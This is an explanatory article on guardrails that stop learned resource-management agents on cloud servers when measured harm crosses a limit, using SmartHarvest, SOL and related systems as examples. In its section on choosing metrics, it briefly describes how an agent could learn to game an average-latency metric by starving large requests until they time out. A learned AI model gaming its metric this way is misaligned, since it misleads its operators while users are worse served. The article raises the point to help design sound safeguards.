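# Performance guardrails for learned agents in production: watchdogs that act on measured impact

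## What the guardrail is and what it protects

An end-to-end performance guardrail, which some papers call a safeguard or a watchdog, measures how well a computer system performs while learning software controls part of it. When the measurement crosses a limit, the guardrail stops or restrains the software. It does this without inspecting the software's model. The best-documented examples come from cloud computing, where providers run small control programs on the same servers as their customers' work, so a bad decision by one of these programs can slow that work down.

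Suppose a customer rents ten processor cores for a search service and needs only two or three most of the time. The provider's software predicts how many cores the service will need in the next fraction of a second, keeps those free and lends the rest to a batch job. Then a burst of queries arrives, and the service needs seven cores when the software predicted three. Until the software returns some cores, four cores' worth of queries wait behind a job that isn't urgent. Searches are slow, even though no program has crashed and every component is running as its programmers wrote it.

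Wang, Arya and colleagues (2021), in *SmartHarvest*, built an agent that lends cores in this way on Microsoft's virtualisation software. They cite earlier work in which three quarters of rented machines averaged 25% processor use or less, so the incentive to lend is large. They trained their model to err towards overestimating demand, because an overestimate only reduces lending, while an underestimate slows the customer down. The model will still sometimes guess too low, so they added a guardrail that tracks how long the customer's work waits for a core. When the waits grow long, the guardrail hands every core back and suspends lending.

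### The terms, and what each one refers to

A learned agent is software that repeatedly observes a running system, uses a trained or continually learning model to decide how to change it, and makes the change. The core lender, for example, reads core usage, predicts demand and reassigns cores many times a second. A model that only forecasts demand for a human planner is not a learned agent, because it doesn't change the system itself.

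An impact metric measures how the controlled system or its users are faring, independently of the model's state. Waiting time for a core is an impact metric, but the model's confidence in its prediction and its recent error rate are not. The trigger is the event that meets the guardrail's condition, such as waits exceeding a set length. The mitigation is the action the guardrail then takes, which here is returning the borrowed cores. The fallback is the simpler policy or fixed setting that takes over while the learned agent is stopped. For the core lender, the fallback is to lend nothing, which wastes capacity but doesn't starve anyone of cores.

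A cloud server divides its hardware among several virtual machines (VMs), which are computers implemented in software. Customers install an operating system and programs on a VM as they would on a physical computer. The hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the VMs, runs them. Each VM has virtual processors, and a virtual processor runs only while the hypervisor has assigned it to a physical core. When more virtual processors are ready to run than there are cores, some wait, and the hypervisor can measure that wait from outside the VM.

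The provider often has only this outside view. Wang, Arya and colleagues observe that cloud customers rarely share performance figures for their applications or let the provider inspect their machines closely. The provider therefore has to assume that any ordinary VM may be running something sensitive to delay. It can measure how long virtual processors wait, and it uses that time as a proxy for harm it cannot observe directly, such as slow searches.

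An average delay can hide slow requests. Suppose 98 of 100 requests finish in 10 milliseconds and the other two take 500. The average is just under 20 milliseconds, which looks healthy. P99, the time that 99% of requests do not exceed, is 500 milliseconds, because only 98 requests finish within 10. If only one request were slow, P99 would be 10 milliseconds. Engineers call the response times of the slowest requests tail latency, and P99 is a common measure of it.

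A service-level objective (SLO) is a stated target for a service. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, gives the example of a search service whose average request should take less than 100 milliseconds. The hundred requests above would easily meet that target, even with the two very slow ones. A target can also concern a resource instead of a response time. For example, one of the agents described below has to keep at least 80% of memory accesses local, meaning served from the server's fast memory.

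These mechanisms do not prove that an agent is safe. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of algorithms that use predictions, distinguishes operational mechanisms such as circuit breakers and fallbacks from methods with a proved bound on how much worse than the ideal an algorithm can do. Monitoring an agent's performance and keeping a simple policy in reserve does not establish such a bound. The survey recommends that an evaluation state the observed signal, the reversible action, whether the fallback is feasible, and the evidence that justifies switching to it. A guardrail has to supply all of these, so the list is a reasonable specification for one.

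### Watchdogs before there was learning

Automatic monitoring and repair are much older than learned agents on servers. Isard's *Autopilot* described the system Microsoft built to run data centres of tens or hundreds of thousands of computers with little human intervention. The system installed software, monitored machines, and repaired faulty software and hardware.

Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *SOL*, counted 77 kinds of agent on the individual servers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. An agent here is any background program with a narrow management task, and none of the 77 kinds learned on the server. The largest group, 25 kinds, configures hardware, software and data. Another 23 run standing services such as creating VMs, 18 monitor and log, and two give human operators access. Only two kinds control resources such as power and memory, but they run every few seconds.

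The remaining seven are watchdogs, which check for problems such as full disks, intrusions and hardware errors, and either raise an alarm or act on their own. They run on the server because some of the evidence exists only there, or because a check from elsewhere would come too late to protect the customer. They also have few resources to use; the survey gives the example of one limited to 1% of processor time and 200 megabytes of memory.

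Azure already required node agents, the programs that manage a single server, to have their own watchdogs, as Wang, Berger and colleagues briefly mention. SOL, the framework they propose in the same paper, extends this requirement to agents that learn. Such agents can fail in new ways, and a team can discover few of these failures in advance.

### Why checking the model in advance is not enough

Developers usually train a model on recorded data, test it on data it has not seen, and release it if it passes. Centralised systems follow this process, training on data from all servers and answering prediction requests over the network.

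The core lender cannot rely on central training because it predicts only a few hundredths of a second ahead, and a model trained on centrally stored records would always describe a workload that has since changed. The records are also hard to move off the server. According to Wang, Berger and colleagues, scanning the memory of a single 16-gigabyte VM about three times a second produces 100 megabytes of measurements a minute. The model therefore learns on the server, from whatever customers are running there, so nobody can test in advance the version that will later misjudge the search service.

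Wang, Arya and colleagues explain why profiling each workload first rarely works in a public cloud. Offline profiling needs realistic inputs, which are often unavailable until the VM runs in production, and profiling in production requires knowing when a closed VM has shown its typical behaviour. Advance work is still useful for testing the learning procedure. They used recorded data to choose the five inputs to their model, and tuned its settings on the most delay-sensitive workloads they had. These tests don't show what the model will learn on a particular server.

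Even a good model can sit inside an agent that does harm. Wang, Berger and colleagues go through the ways:

- A misconfigured driver can feed the model nonsense, and the model will usually go on learning and predicting as if nothing were wrong.
- A workload may change at random, so that no amount of data makes it predictable.
- The agent runs at lower priority than the customers' work, so a busy server may pause it at the worst moment. When it resumes, it acts on a prediction about conditions that have passed.
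- The server may be oversubscribed or under a power cap, with so little slack that an agent's attempt to save resources hurts somebody even when its predictions are right.

Testers can check an agent more thoroughly if its model never changes after release, but bad readings, pauses and overloaded servers still affect it.

### How SOL arranges an agent

SOL, short for Safe On-node Learning, is a C++ framework. A developer fills in a fixed set of functions and says how often each should run, and SOL schedules them. The Model functions learn and predict, and the Actuator functions change the server. Each group runs in its own loop on a separate thread, and the Model loop passes only predictions to the Actuator loop, through a queue. The table shows the core-lending agent, which Wang, Berger and colleagues rebuilt in SOL.

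| Function | General task | In the core-lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Model loop* | | |
| CollectData | Read measurements | Read how many cores the customers' VMs are using |
| ValidateData | Reject readings that are impossible or would mislead the model | Drop out-of-range values, and readings from periods when customers used every core they had |
| CommitData, UpdateModel | Store accepted readings and learn from them | Adjust the demand predictor |
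| ModelPredict | Produce a prediction with an expiry time | Predict the most cores customers will need in the next window |
| AssessModel | Check whether the model is accurate enough to use | Measure how often its predictions left customers without an idle core |
| DefaultPredict | Supply a cautious substitute prediction | Lend fewer cores |
| *Actuator loop* | | |
| TakeAction | Change the server, with or without a prediction | Lend or return cores |
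| AssessPerformance | Measure the agent's impact, ignoring the model | Check the P99 time that customers' virtual processors wait for a core |
| Mitigate | Limit the harm | Return all borrowed cores and stop lending |
| CleanUp | Stop the agent and restore the server | Kill the agent and return all borrowed cores |

One pass through the Model loop is a learning epoch. The loop collects readings, keeps the valid ones, and once it has enough, updates the model and queues a prediction. If too few valid readings arrive before the epoch's time runs out, SOL sends the default prediction instead. SOL also runs AssessModel after every set number of epochs. While the model is failing that check, SOL replaces its predictions with defaults but lets it keep learning, so it has a chance to recover without doing damage in the meantime. ValidateData and AssessModel are model-side checks, which examine the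 agent's data or accuracy before harm shows in the system.

Predictions have an expiry time because a paused agent could easily resume and act on an outdated one. A forecast of core demand for the next few hundredths of a second, for example, is useless a second later. Default predictions expire too, since they also rest on recent readings. If the Actuator receives no fresh prediction within a maximum time, SOL calls TakeAction without one. The developer must write a safe response for that case, and the core lender's is to return all the borrowed cores.

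This is also why learning and acting run in separate loops. Learning takes more computation than acting, so it stalls first on a crowded server. In a single loop, a stalled model would leave the last decision in force, and the cores would stay lent out until the stall ended, even if the customer needed them back. With separate loops, the Actuator can keep taking cautious actions while the model gets no processor time.

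AssessPerformance and Mitigate together form the end-to-end guardrail. SOL runs AssessPerformance at regular intervals. If the result is unacceptable, SOL calls Mitigate and halts the Actuator's ordinary actions until the harmful condition has gone. Wang, Berger and colleagues call this the agent's last line of defence because it can catch harm that the other checks miss. ValidateData catches only the kinds of bad readings that the developer thought to test for, AssessModel catches inaccuracy, and expiry times catch delay. None of them catches other kinds of fault, or harm that arises when the data, model and timing are all fine but the server has no spare capacity. Waiting times grow in all of these cases, so a check on waiting times can detect the harm whatever the cause.

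The drawback of this position, which the same paper acknowledges, is that an impact metric often changes only after the harm has begun. The original core lender did not check model accuracy and left accuracy problems to its guardrail. The SOL version added an accuracy check to catch some of them sooner.

CleanUp is a manual backup to the last line of defense. An operator can call it at any time without knowing how the agent works, even if the agent has crashed or hung, and calling it twice does no harm. This matters because different teams write different agents, and the engineer on duty at night may have to remove one that somebody else built.

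The functions have the same names in every agent but guard against different harms. Wang, Berger and colleagues built two further agents to demonstrate the framework. SmartOverclock raises processor speed when it predicts that a workload will benefit. Its guardrail mainly protects the provider, who pays for wasted power. It checks whether the processors are doing enough useful work to justify the higher speed, and returns them to normal speed if they are not. SmartMemory moves less-used data to slower, cheaper memory. Its guardrail counts accesses to the slow memory and moves the most heavily used data back when they exceed 20% of all accesses. The framework cannot choose these quantities or limits, so it requires the developer to specify them before the agent runs. Wang, Berger and colleagues argue that the extra work is justified because it makes the agent easier to manage in production.

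The extra work can require little code. The core lender took about 1,900 lines in its original form and 1,990 in SOL, including the full set of checks. Line counts don't reflect the harder work of determining what to measure and how much harm to accept.

### Production use and successors

The core lender had a guardrail in 2021, but it was written for that one agent. A year later, SOL made the guardrail a required component with a defined interface, and it is the natural starting point for the later literature. There is little evidence that anyone has run SOL at scale. Its published tests used a single server and faults that the researchers injected. Wang's 2022 Stanford dissertation, *Improving cloud efficiency with online learning*, combines the two projects and also presents SOL through the three demonstration agents.

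Core lending did reach customers' servers. Microsoft's *Azure Research* group lists "Harvest VMs v2", based on the 2021 paper, as in production since January 2023. The entry does not show whether the production version includes the learned predictor or its guardrail. The 2021 software could also run without predictions by keeping a fixed number of cores in reserve, and a product built that way would contain no learned agent. SOL is not on the list, but this is only weak evidence about whether it was deployed, because the list covers only some of the group's main transfers.

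In *Wave*, Humphries, Novaković and colleagues (2024) at Google and Stanford moved several kinds of server-management software from the main processors to the small processors of a SmartNIC, a network card with its own computing power. They included SOL's memory policy partly because learning takes up a lot of time on cores that could otherwise serve customers. Each component in *Wave* also has a watchdog that stays on the main server and kills the component's agent when it malfunctions. For example, the watchdog for a scheduler, the program that decides which task runs next on each core, terminates an agent that has made no decision for more than 20 milliseconds. A watchdog of this kind would miss an agent that made terrible decisions promptly, so it complements a check on waiting times but cannot replace one.

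Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the main published criticism of SOL in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*. They object that SOL ties each check to a single agent, when several agents may jointly cause a slowdown, and that it leaves developers too much to write. In *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that newer agents, which carry out cloud operations more broadly, still lack a foundation for safe operation.

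## A worked case: lending out idle processor cores

Wang, Arya and colleagues published the settings of SmartHarvest, their system for lending out idle processor cores, in enough detail to trace what its guardrail does from the first shortage of cores until lending stops.

Some idle cores in a data centre are unrented, and others are rented but not in use. Ambati, Goiri and colleagues proposed a class of VM that runs on unrented cores in *Providing SLOs for Resource-Harvesting VMs in Cloud Platforms*. Lending an unrented core disturbs paying customers no more than renting it to another customer would. SmartHarvest also lends idle cores that customers have rented and can need back at any time.

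A single low-priority virtual machine, called an ElasticVM, borrows the idle cores. It always keeps at least one core of its own, and it has as many virtual processors as the server has physical cores. Mitigation therefore does little harm to the batch job, which slows down but keeps running even if the agent reclaims every borrowed core.

### Predicting the next 25 milliseconds

The agent divides time into learning windows of 25 milliseconds. During each window, it reads from the hypervisor every 50 microseconds (µs) how many cores the customers' VMs are using, which gives about 500 readings. It uses the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of these readings to predict the most cores that customers will use at any moment in the next window. If customers have rented ten cores and the agent predicts a peak of six, it lends the other four to the ElasticVM. If customers are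 using two cores at the time, the other four of their six stay idle as a buffer against a sudden rise in demand.

A separate linear model for each possible core count estimates the penalty for choosing that count, and the agent picks the count with the lowest estimate. The penalty grows with the distance between the prediction and the true peak, and an underestimate adds a fixed amount equal to the number of cores rented. If each core of error counts as one unit, then with ten rented cores and a true peak of five, a prediction of seven has a penalty of 2 and a prediction of four has a penalty of 11.

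The agent has to predict demand because reassigning cores is slow. Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, can take up to 10 milliseconds to apply a new assignment, since it waits until it next schedules the affected VMs. An agent that only reacted to bursts would leave customers short of cores during this delay each time.

Wang, Arya and colleagues aimed to limit any increase in customers' P99 response time to 10%. They could check this in their experiments because they ran the customers' workloads themselves. Response times are hidden on a real cloud server, so one of the agent's two safeguards relies on the number of busy cores and the other on how long virtual processors wait for a core.

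### When the idle buffer runs out

The short-term safeguard uses the count of busy cores. If any reading shows that customers are using every core assigned to them, the agent ends the window early and ignores its model for the next window. Instead, it gives customers one core more than the most they used in the past second, up to the number they rent.

When the buffer is empty, the agent cannot tell whether customers are waiting for more cores or have exactly as many as they need. This also leaves the model without a correct answer to learn from. If three cores are assigned and all three are busy, the true demand could be three or seven. The larger allocation usually reveals the real peak, and training can resume with data from a period that the model misjudged.

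The one-second memory strongly affects how well this works. In the tests, Microsoft's Bing search service used 1.3 cores on average, but its peak within a 25-millisecond window averaged seven. If it has reached seven in the past second, a single shortage raises its allocation straight to eight. After a quiet second, the same burst is harder to cover. Suppose the service has three cores, has used no more than three in the past second, and suddenly needs seven. The rule adds a fourth core, then a fifth when all four are busy at the next reading, and so on. At about 10 milliseconds a step, the service has seven cores after roughly 40 milliseconds. (This figure is calculated from the published algorithm, not measured.) Wang, Arya and colleagues also built a more aggressive version that avoids this delay by returning all the cores at the first shortage.

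This safeguard is closer to a model-side check than to an end-to-end guardrail because it mainly detects predictions that were too low.

### When customers keep waiting

Some workloads vary so unpredictably that the model repeatedly underestimates how many cores they need. The short-term safeguard corrects one window, but then the model takes over again and its next prediction is also wrong. The long-term safeguard, which is the actual guardrail, is meant for this situation.

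In each 500-millisecond window, the agent collects the waits for a physical core from all the customers' VMs. It counts the window as bad if at least 1% of the waits exceed 50 µs, which roughly means that the P99 wait has passed 50 µs. On the test server, the P99 wait was typically below 6 µs when idle cores were plentiful, so this threshold is more than eight times the normal level. After two bad windows in a row, the agent returns every borrowed core and stops lending, then tries lending again 10 seconds later. During the pause, the model keeps learning from the customers' unrestricted demand.

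The 50 µs limit suits some customers better than others. Memcached, an in-memory data store, had a P99 response time of 421 µs without lending. One 50 µs wait is 12% of that, slightly more than the 10% allowance. For a service that takes tens of milliseconds to answer, the same wait is negligible, and the guardrail might stop lending that nobody would have noticed. Wang, Arya and colleagues used the settings they had tuned on delay-sensitive workloads for every customer, which is safer because it risks stopping harmless lending rather than slowing customers down.

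### How long detection takes

These settings delay detection. Suppose a shortage begins 300 milliseconds into a 500-millisecond window, and from then on a fifth of all waits exceed 50 µs.

| Time since onset | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Customers' virtual processors begin to wait for cores |
| Within about 0.05 ms | A reading finds no idle core, and the short-term safeguard fires |
| About 10 ms | Extra cores arrive, but the model soon guesses low again |
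| 200 ms | The first 500 ms window closes with 8% of its waits too long |
| 700 ms | The second window closes, also bad, and the guardrail triggers |
| By 710 ms | Customers have all their cores back |
| About 10.7 s | Lending resumes |

The delay depends on how bad the harm is and when in a window it begins. Let *p* be the share of waits that exceed 50 µs during the harm. A window is bad if at least 1% of its waits are that long, so the harm must fill at least 0.01/*p* of the window, or 5/*p* milliseconds. If the harm begins early enough to fill that much of the current window, that window is the first of the two bad ones. Otherwise, the next window is the first. The trigger therefore comes between 500 + 5/*p* and 1,000 + 5/*p* milliseconds after the harm begins.

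| Share of waits over 50 µs | Harm needed to make a window bad | Earliest trigger | Latest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 ms | 0.505 s | 1.005 s |
| 20% | 25 ms | 0.525 s | 1.025 s |
| 2% | 250 ms | 0.75 s | 1.25 s |
| 1% | 500 ms | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Under 1% | No amount is enough | Never | Never |

The guardrail detects severe harm after about 0.5 to 1 second and marginal harm within about 1.5 seconds. Moving the cores takes up to 10 milliseconds more.

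The calculation assumes that the 500-millisecond windows don't overlap, that waits are spread evenly over time, and that there were no long waits before the onset. It also assumes that the agent evaluates each window as soon as it closes. In the published algorithm, the agent runs this check as part of the step that reassigns cores, once per learning window. The check could therefore come about 35 milliseconds late, including the 10-millisecond pause after a reassignment.

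The guardrail's most important assumption is that the harm is steady. A severe shortage that filled every other window would never trigger it, even though customers would be short of cores half the time.

These services receive many requests during a delay of half a second to a second. At the test load of 500 queries a second, the search service receives 250 to 500, and Memcached, at 40,000 requests a second, receives 20,000 to 40,000. The short-term safeguard is meant to limit the damage to those requests, but we are assuming that waits haven't returned to normal, which means it isn't fully succeeding.

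### What the lending achieved

Wang, Arya and colleagues tested SmartHarvest on the search service, Memcached, a translation program and a handwriting recogniser. Each ran in a ten-core VM beside a synthetic batch program that used every core it could get. SmartHarvest lent between 1.5 and 3.5 cores on average and kept the P99 response time within the 10% limit for all four.

SmartHarvest was compared with two simpler policies. The first keeps a fixed number of idle cores in reserve and adjusts the lending as usage changes. For the search service, a reserve of four was enough to stay within the limit while lending over five cores, more than SmartHarvest lent. Memcached needed a reserve of at least seven, which left at most two cores to lend. A provider that knew its customers' workloads could pick the right reserve for each and often lend more than SmartHarvest does. Without that knowledge,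 any single reserve either wastes cores on some customers or slows others down.

The second policy predicts that customers will need as many cores in the next 25 milliseconds as they did in the last 25. It raised P99 response times by more than 50% for the translation program and the handwriting recogniser, even though it returned every core for the next window whenever customers ran out. That safety reaction evidently came too late. Because each move of cores takes up to 10 milliseconds, a good prediction prevents harm that cannot be undone even by returning every core immediately.

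SmartHarvest also kept response times low as load changed. When Memcached ran for a minute each at 80,000, 20,000 and 160,000 requests a second, the agent lent 1.6 cores on average. When real batch jobs replaced the synthetic one, they finished two to three times as fast with borrowed cores as on a single core.

These results come from the predictor and both safeguards working together, so they don't show how much protection the guardrail added. Wang, Berger and colleagues, who later rebuilt the agent in SOL, wrote that the original work had not fully explored the design of its safeguards. The test server's timings were also unusually regular, because the researchers had turned off power management and the sharing of one core between two threads. A provider would need to measure normal waits on its own servers before adopting the 50 µs limit.

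### Core lending in 2026

If cores could move fast enough, the agent might not need to predict at all. *Harvesting Spare CPU Resources in Container Systems* (Hall, Sarma and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with HarvestContainers, a system that lends cores between containers, which are packages of software that share one operating system rather than each having their own. Its code runs inside that operating system, on a reserved core. It detects a change in a core's state in under 60 nanoseconds and completes a reassignment in 30 microseconds, compared with SmartHarvest's 10 milliseconds.

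HarvestContainers replaces the learned predictor with a rule. It watches a service for a minute without lending any cores and records the fraction of each second that the service keeps all its cores busy. It uses the highest and lowest values as limits. During lending, it adds a core to the reserve when the fraction rises above the upper limit and removes one when it falls below the lower limit. If the reserve is already at its maximum and the fraction is still too high, the system stops lending and observes for another minute. This step resembles a guardrail's trigger and mitigation, although it measures demand for cores rather than harm to the service. The rule has no learned model that could make prediction errors, but an unrepresentative minute of observation would still produce bad limits.

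In tests with three services, each given eight cores, HarvestContainers lent up to 75% of the unused cores and kept P99 response times within 4% of normal. Much of this result came from the speed of its method for lending cores. With Memcached handling 80,000 requests a second, Hall and colleagues lent 2.4 cores using this method and 0.1 using the standard Linux one, which takes several milliseconds.

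They also compared their system with SmartHarvest, which they had to simulate because Microsoft has not released its code. Under the same Memcached load, the simulated version lent at most 0.2 cores with a reserve of four or five, and P99 still rose by up to 14%. A reserve of six protected Memcached but left nothing useful to lend. When they added SmartHarvest's type of predictor, a brief spike late in one window led it to reserve all eight cores for the next. The simulation used Linux's slow core reassignment instead of Hyper-V's, so the results are stronger evidence against slow reassignment than against SmartHarvest.

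The two teams disagree about whether faster reassignment makes learning unnecessary. Wang, Arya and colleagues had also modified Hyper-V to move cores in hundreds of microseconds, and found that prediction still helped, because frequent wrong moves hurt customers even when each one is quick. Hall and colleagues, who move cores even faster, argue that a rule responding to current demand works better than prediction. Sameh Elnikety of Microsoft Research co-wrote both papers.

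HarvestContainers also addresses slowdowns that can't be detected by counting busy cores. Network traffic interrupts a core, and the operating system's scheduler counts that core as idle while it handles the data. In the tests, these interrupts raised P99 response times by up to 41% until the system steered them away from the cores the services were using.

Providers can't see inside customers' VMs, so lending cores between them still depends on indirect signs of harm. In *Eunomia*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), working with Huawei Cloud, check once a second how many network packets a VM sends and when its virtual processors run, idle and wake. For each important VM, they train a small model on a day of data collected while the VM has cores to itself, and treat departures from that pattern as harm. When this learned detector finds harm, a fixed rule gives the VM the right to push low-priority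 work off its cores immediately. The right isn't permanent, because with many important virtual processors on a core it could starve the low-priority work completely. In tests, important VMs performed about as well as they did alone, and 50 to 64% more low-priority work got done than under the best method that reserved whole cores.

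## Choosing the metric and isolating the agent's effect

An agent that lends cores has a fairly obvious impact metric, because lending too many makes virtual processors wait, and the hypervisor can measure how long they wait. Most agents have no such obvious metric, and with a poor one the guardrail either misses harm or stops the agent when there is no harm. Even a good metric reflects the whole system, including much that the agent does not affect. The designer therefore also has to decide whether the guardrail should act on a bad reading immediately or only after someone has found the cause.

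### What makes a good impact metric

The designers of SOL, Wang, Berger and colleagues, advise developers to measure proxies for whatever the agent puts at risk, and to set the acceptable impact according to business needs. That leaves open how to tell a good proxy from a bad one. A candidate should pass five tests:

- It is close to the harm, so it changes when somebody suffers and otherwise stays steady.
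- The guardrail can read it without relying on the model.
- It changes soon enough for the mitigation to do some good.
- It is detailed enough that one starved customer does not disappear into an average.
- The agent cannot easily improve it without helping anyone.

The metric should be close to the harm, partly because a bad model doesn't always do damage. Wang, Berger and colleagues broke their overclocking agent so that it always chose the highest processor speed. The broken agent still got good results on a heavily loaded data store, which always benefits from extra speed. An impact metric should stay within its limit in that case, even though a check on the model should fail. For the same reason, a model's error rate, such as the one Saxena and colleagues limit for a storage predictor, is not an impact metric.

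Averaging causes trouble even in SmartHarvest's guardrail, because it pools the waits of all customers' VMs. In a 500-millisecond window, a virtual processor that waits 10 milliseconds each time can record at most 50 waits, while healthy ones that wait a few microseconds may record thousands. If one starved processor contributes 50 long waits and the others contribute 9,950 short ones, only 0.5% of the waits are long, which is below the 1% required to trigger the guardrail. More severe starvation is even harder to detect this way, because the processor records fewer waits. Measuring each VM separately and triggering on the worst one would avoid this, as would setting a limit on the longest wait. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a rule that no task ready to run should wait more than 100 milliseconds.

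The last test is easy to overlook. If the metric is the average response time of completed requests, an agent can lower it by starving large requests until they time out and drop out of the average, even though the service gets worse. The agent may learn to do this by trial and error if its training rewards a low average. Including unfinished requests in the metric, with the time they have waited so far, fixes this.

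### The overclocking and memory agents

Overclocking, which means running a processor above its normal speed, uses much more power and can shorten the hardware's life. It is worthwhile only when a program can use the extra speed. To judge this, the guardrail on SOL's overclocking agent combines three counters built into the processor:

α = (unhalted cycles − stalled cycles) / total cycles

A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. The core is awake during an unhalted cycle, and a stalled cycle is an unhalted one in which the core makes no progress, often because it is waiting for data from memory. In 100 cycles, a core busy with calculations might have 90 unhalted and 15 stalled, so α is (90 − 15)/100, or 0.75. A core that mostly waits for memory might have 90 and 75, which gives 0.15, and a nearly idle one might have 10 and 3, which gives 0.07. Only the program on the first core would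 run much faster on a faster clock.

So α shows whether a workload could benefit from overclocking, not whether overclocking has helped or hurt anyone. A low α at high speed does imply wasted power, which is the harm the designers had in mind. But α does not measure how much power the server draws or how fast the hardware is wearing out. If a busy VM ran on a server close to its power limit, its α would be high and the guardrail would permit overclocking, even if that left too little power for neighbouring VMs.

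The guardrail triggers when the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds falls below a threshold. At least nine tenths of the readings must therefore be low, which takes about 90 seconds of inactivity if the readings are evenly spaced. Roughly 10 seconds of renewed activity are enough to lift the restriction. Wang, Berger and colleagues had in mind VMs that sit idle for many minutes, such as one that processes data for half an hour in every hour. For that VM, a 90-second delay wastes power during at most 5% of the idle half-hour.

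The memory agent's metric is the share of memory accesses that go to slow memory over the agent's last learning period of 38.4 seconds, and its limit is 20%. Hardware counters record the accesses to each kind of memory, while the model learns from periodic scans that show which pages of memory programs have touched. A fault in the scanning could therefore cause the model to make bad decisions, but the guardrail's measurement would still be accurate.

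The share of slow accesses measures harm only indirectly. If a slow access takes *r* times as long as a fast one, and a share *s* of accesses are slow, the average access takes 1 + *s*(*r* − 1) times as long as it would with fast memory alone. At the 20% limit, accesses take 40% longer on average if slow memory is three times slower, and 10% longer if it is one and a half times slower. Neither would slow a program much if it rarely uses main memory. A nearly idle VM could make a few hundred accesses, half of them slow, and far exceed the limit without harm, so a sensible rule would also require a minimum number of accesses.

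A server-wide share can also hide a problem that affects only a small customer. Suppose a large VM makes 950 million accesses, 10% of them to slow memory, and a small VM makes 50 million, 80% of them to slow memory. The server-wide share is 13.5%, well within the limit, despite the small VM's 80%.

| Test | α, for overclocking | Share of slow accesses, for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the harm | Indicates wasted power, but omits total power use and wear | Indicates slower programs, but the slowdown depends on the hardware and the program |
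| Readable without the model | Yes, from processor counters | Yes, from counters separate from the model's page scans |
| Fast enough | Suits idle periods of many minutes | Covers the last 38.4 seconds |
| Detailed enough | Only if calculated for each VM | Only if calculated for each VM |
| Hard to improve without helping anyone | Yes, because the agent has little influence on it | Mostly; the agent can lower it by leaving everything in fast memory, which saves nothing but harms nobody |

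### Taking the metric from the agent's reward

Many learned agents already calculate a measure of success. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to choose actions that increase it. Saxena and colleagues suggest that software could automatically extract a guardrail's performance metric from this reward function. This would save work, since the developers have already chosen what to measure and written the code for it. Saxena and colleagues add that other properties, such as fairness across the whole system, need input from somebody who knows the system.

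A guardrail based on the agent's reward would miss the same problems the reward misses. SmartHarvest's model has the same issue, although it learns from penalties for wrong predictions instead of rewards. When a customer is short of cores, measured usage can match the prediction exactly. A guardrail built on the training penalty would then miss the shortage, which shows up only in the waiting time.

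A guardrail can share a flaw with the agent's reward even when the two read different counters. The overclocking agent's reward depends on the processor speed and on how many instructions the VM completes per second. Wang, Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction rate is an imperfect sign of whether overclocking helps, though it works for most well-optimised programs. A program that checks in a tight loop whether a message has arrived can complete more instructions at a higher speed without doing more for its user. It can also have a high α. Both the reward and the guardrail rest on the assumption that an active core is doing useful work.

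Errors in the reward are more dangerous than ordinary measurement errors, because learning favours whatever raises the reward, including actions that are rewarded by mistake. A falling reward is still worth an alarm, since it means the agent is getting worse at what it was trained to do, but a high reward is much weaker evidence that users are well served.

### Idle processors that look busy

Processor utilisation, the share of time that processors spend busy, can be the wrong metric for a guardrail on a crowded server, even though it is easy to measure and seems an obvious choice. *What Are You (M)Waiting For* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that it was a poor guide to interference between customers in a large public cloud.

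The cause was how virtual processors go idle. An idle virtual processor can run an instruction called `hlt`, which returns control to the hypervisor so that another virtual processor can use the core. The instruction `mwait` instead puts the core to sleep until something writes to a chosen memory location, and the core wakes faster. If the provider lets VMs run `mwait` directly on the hardware, a data store with dedicated cores responds about 20% faster on average than with `hlt`. But the hypervisor then receives no signal that the virtual processor is idle, so it counts the processor as 100% busy and leaves it on the core until another event, such as a timer, interrupts. In controlled tests on a shared core, an idle VM raised its neighbour's tail latency up to threefold.

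This case involved no learned agent, but a utilisation guardrail would have gone wrong on these servers with either figure. The hypervisor's figure showed cores as busy when they had no work, and the figure from inside the VMs suggested spare capacity while other customers waited.

Wang, Jia and colleagues instead use the steal-time ratio, the fraction of time that a virtual processor is ready to run but cannot get a core. They treat more than 5% in a three-second sample as noticeable interference. Three regions, all with low average utilisation, had between about 36,000 and 100,000 of these events per 10,000 machines. Like the core lender's metric, steal time measures waiting for a core, but it adds the waits together. Five per cent of three seconds is 150 milliseconds, which could be a single stall or 3,000 waits of 50 µs, and the two would affect a service very differently.

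The researchers changed the hypervisor so it could again detect idle virtual processors. Steal events then fell by 85 to 97% in the three regions within about ten days. Across the wider deployment, daily alarms fell from 512 to 197 per 10,000 machines, even though the provider went from selling 1% more virtual processors than it had physical ones to selling about 20% more. Utilisation had been low all along, so the provider could not have used it to tell that this capacity was safe to sell.

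### Finding out whether the agent is responsible

Metrics close to the user's experience are often the hardest to attribute to the agent. A learned agent can slow a search, but so can a burst of queries, a failing disk, a network fault or a new version of the search software. Waits for a core have fewer possible causes, and accesses to slow memory have essentially one if only the agent moves data there. A designer can therefore choose a metric that is further from the harm but easier to attribute to the agent.

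When many factors can change the metric, attributing a change to the agent requires an estimate of what the metric would have been without the agent. Suppose a provider runs a core lender on a randomly chosen half of its servers, and the share of waits longer than 50 µs rises.

| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with the agent | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7 points |
| Servers without it | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.6 points |

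The share of slow waits on the agent's servers has more than doubled, but the other servers show that most of the rise would have happened without the agent. An engineer who saw only the agent's servers might reasonably suspect the agent, which accounts for about 0.1 percentage points, a seventh of the rise. A guardrail with a 1% limit on this share would stop the agent, and the share would fall only to about 1.1%, still over the limit.

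Even the 0.1-point difference could be chance. If each figure comes from 10,000 independent waits, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15 points. Waits on one server tend to be long at the same time, so collecting more from the same servers helps less than it would if they were independent, and adding servers is better. The average could also hide a serious problem, since 0.1 points across 100 servers might come from five servers where the agent adds two points each. The comparison should therefore include the worst servers as well as the mean.

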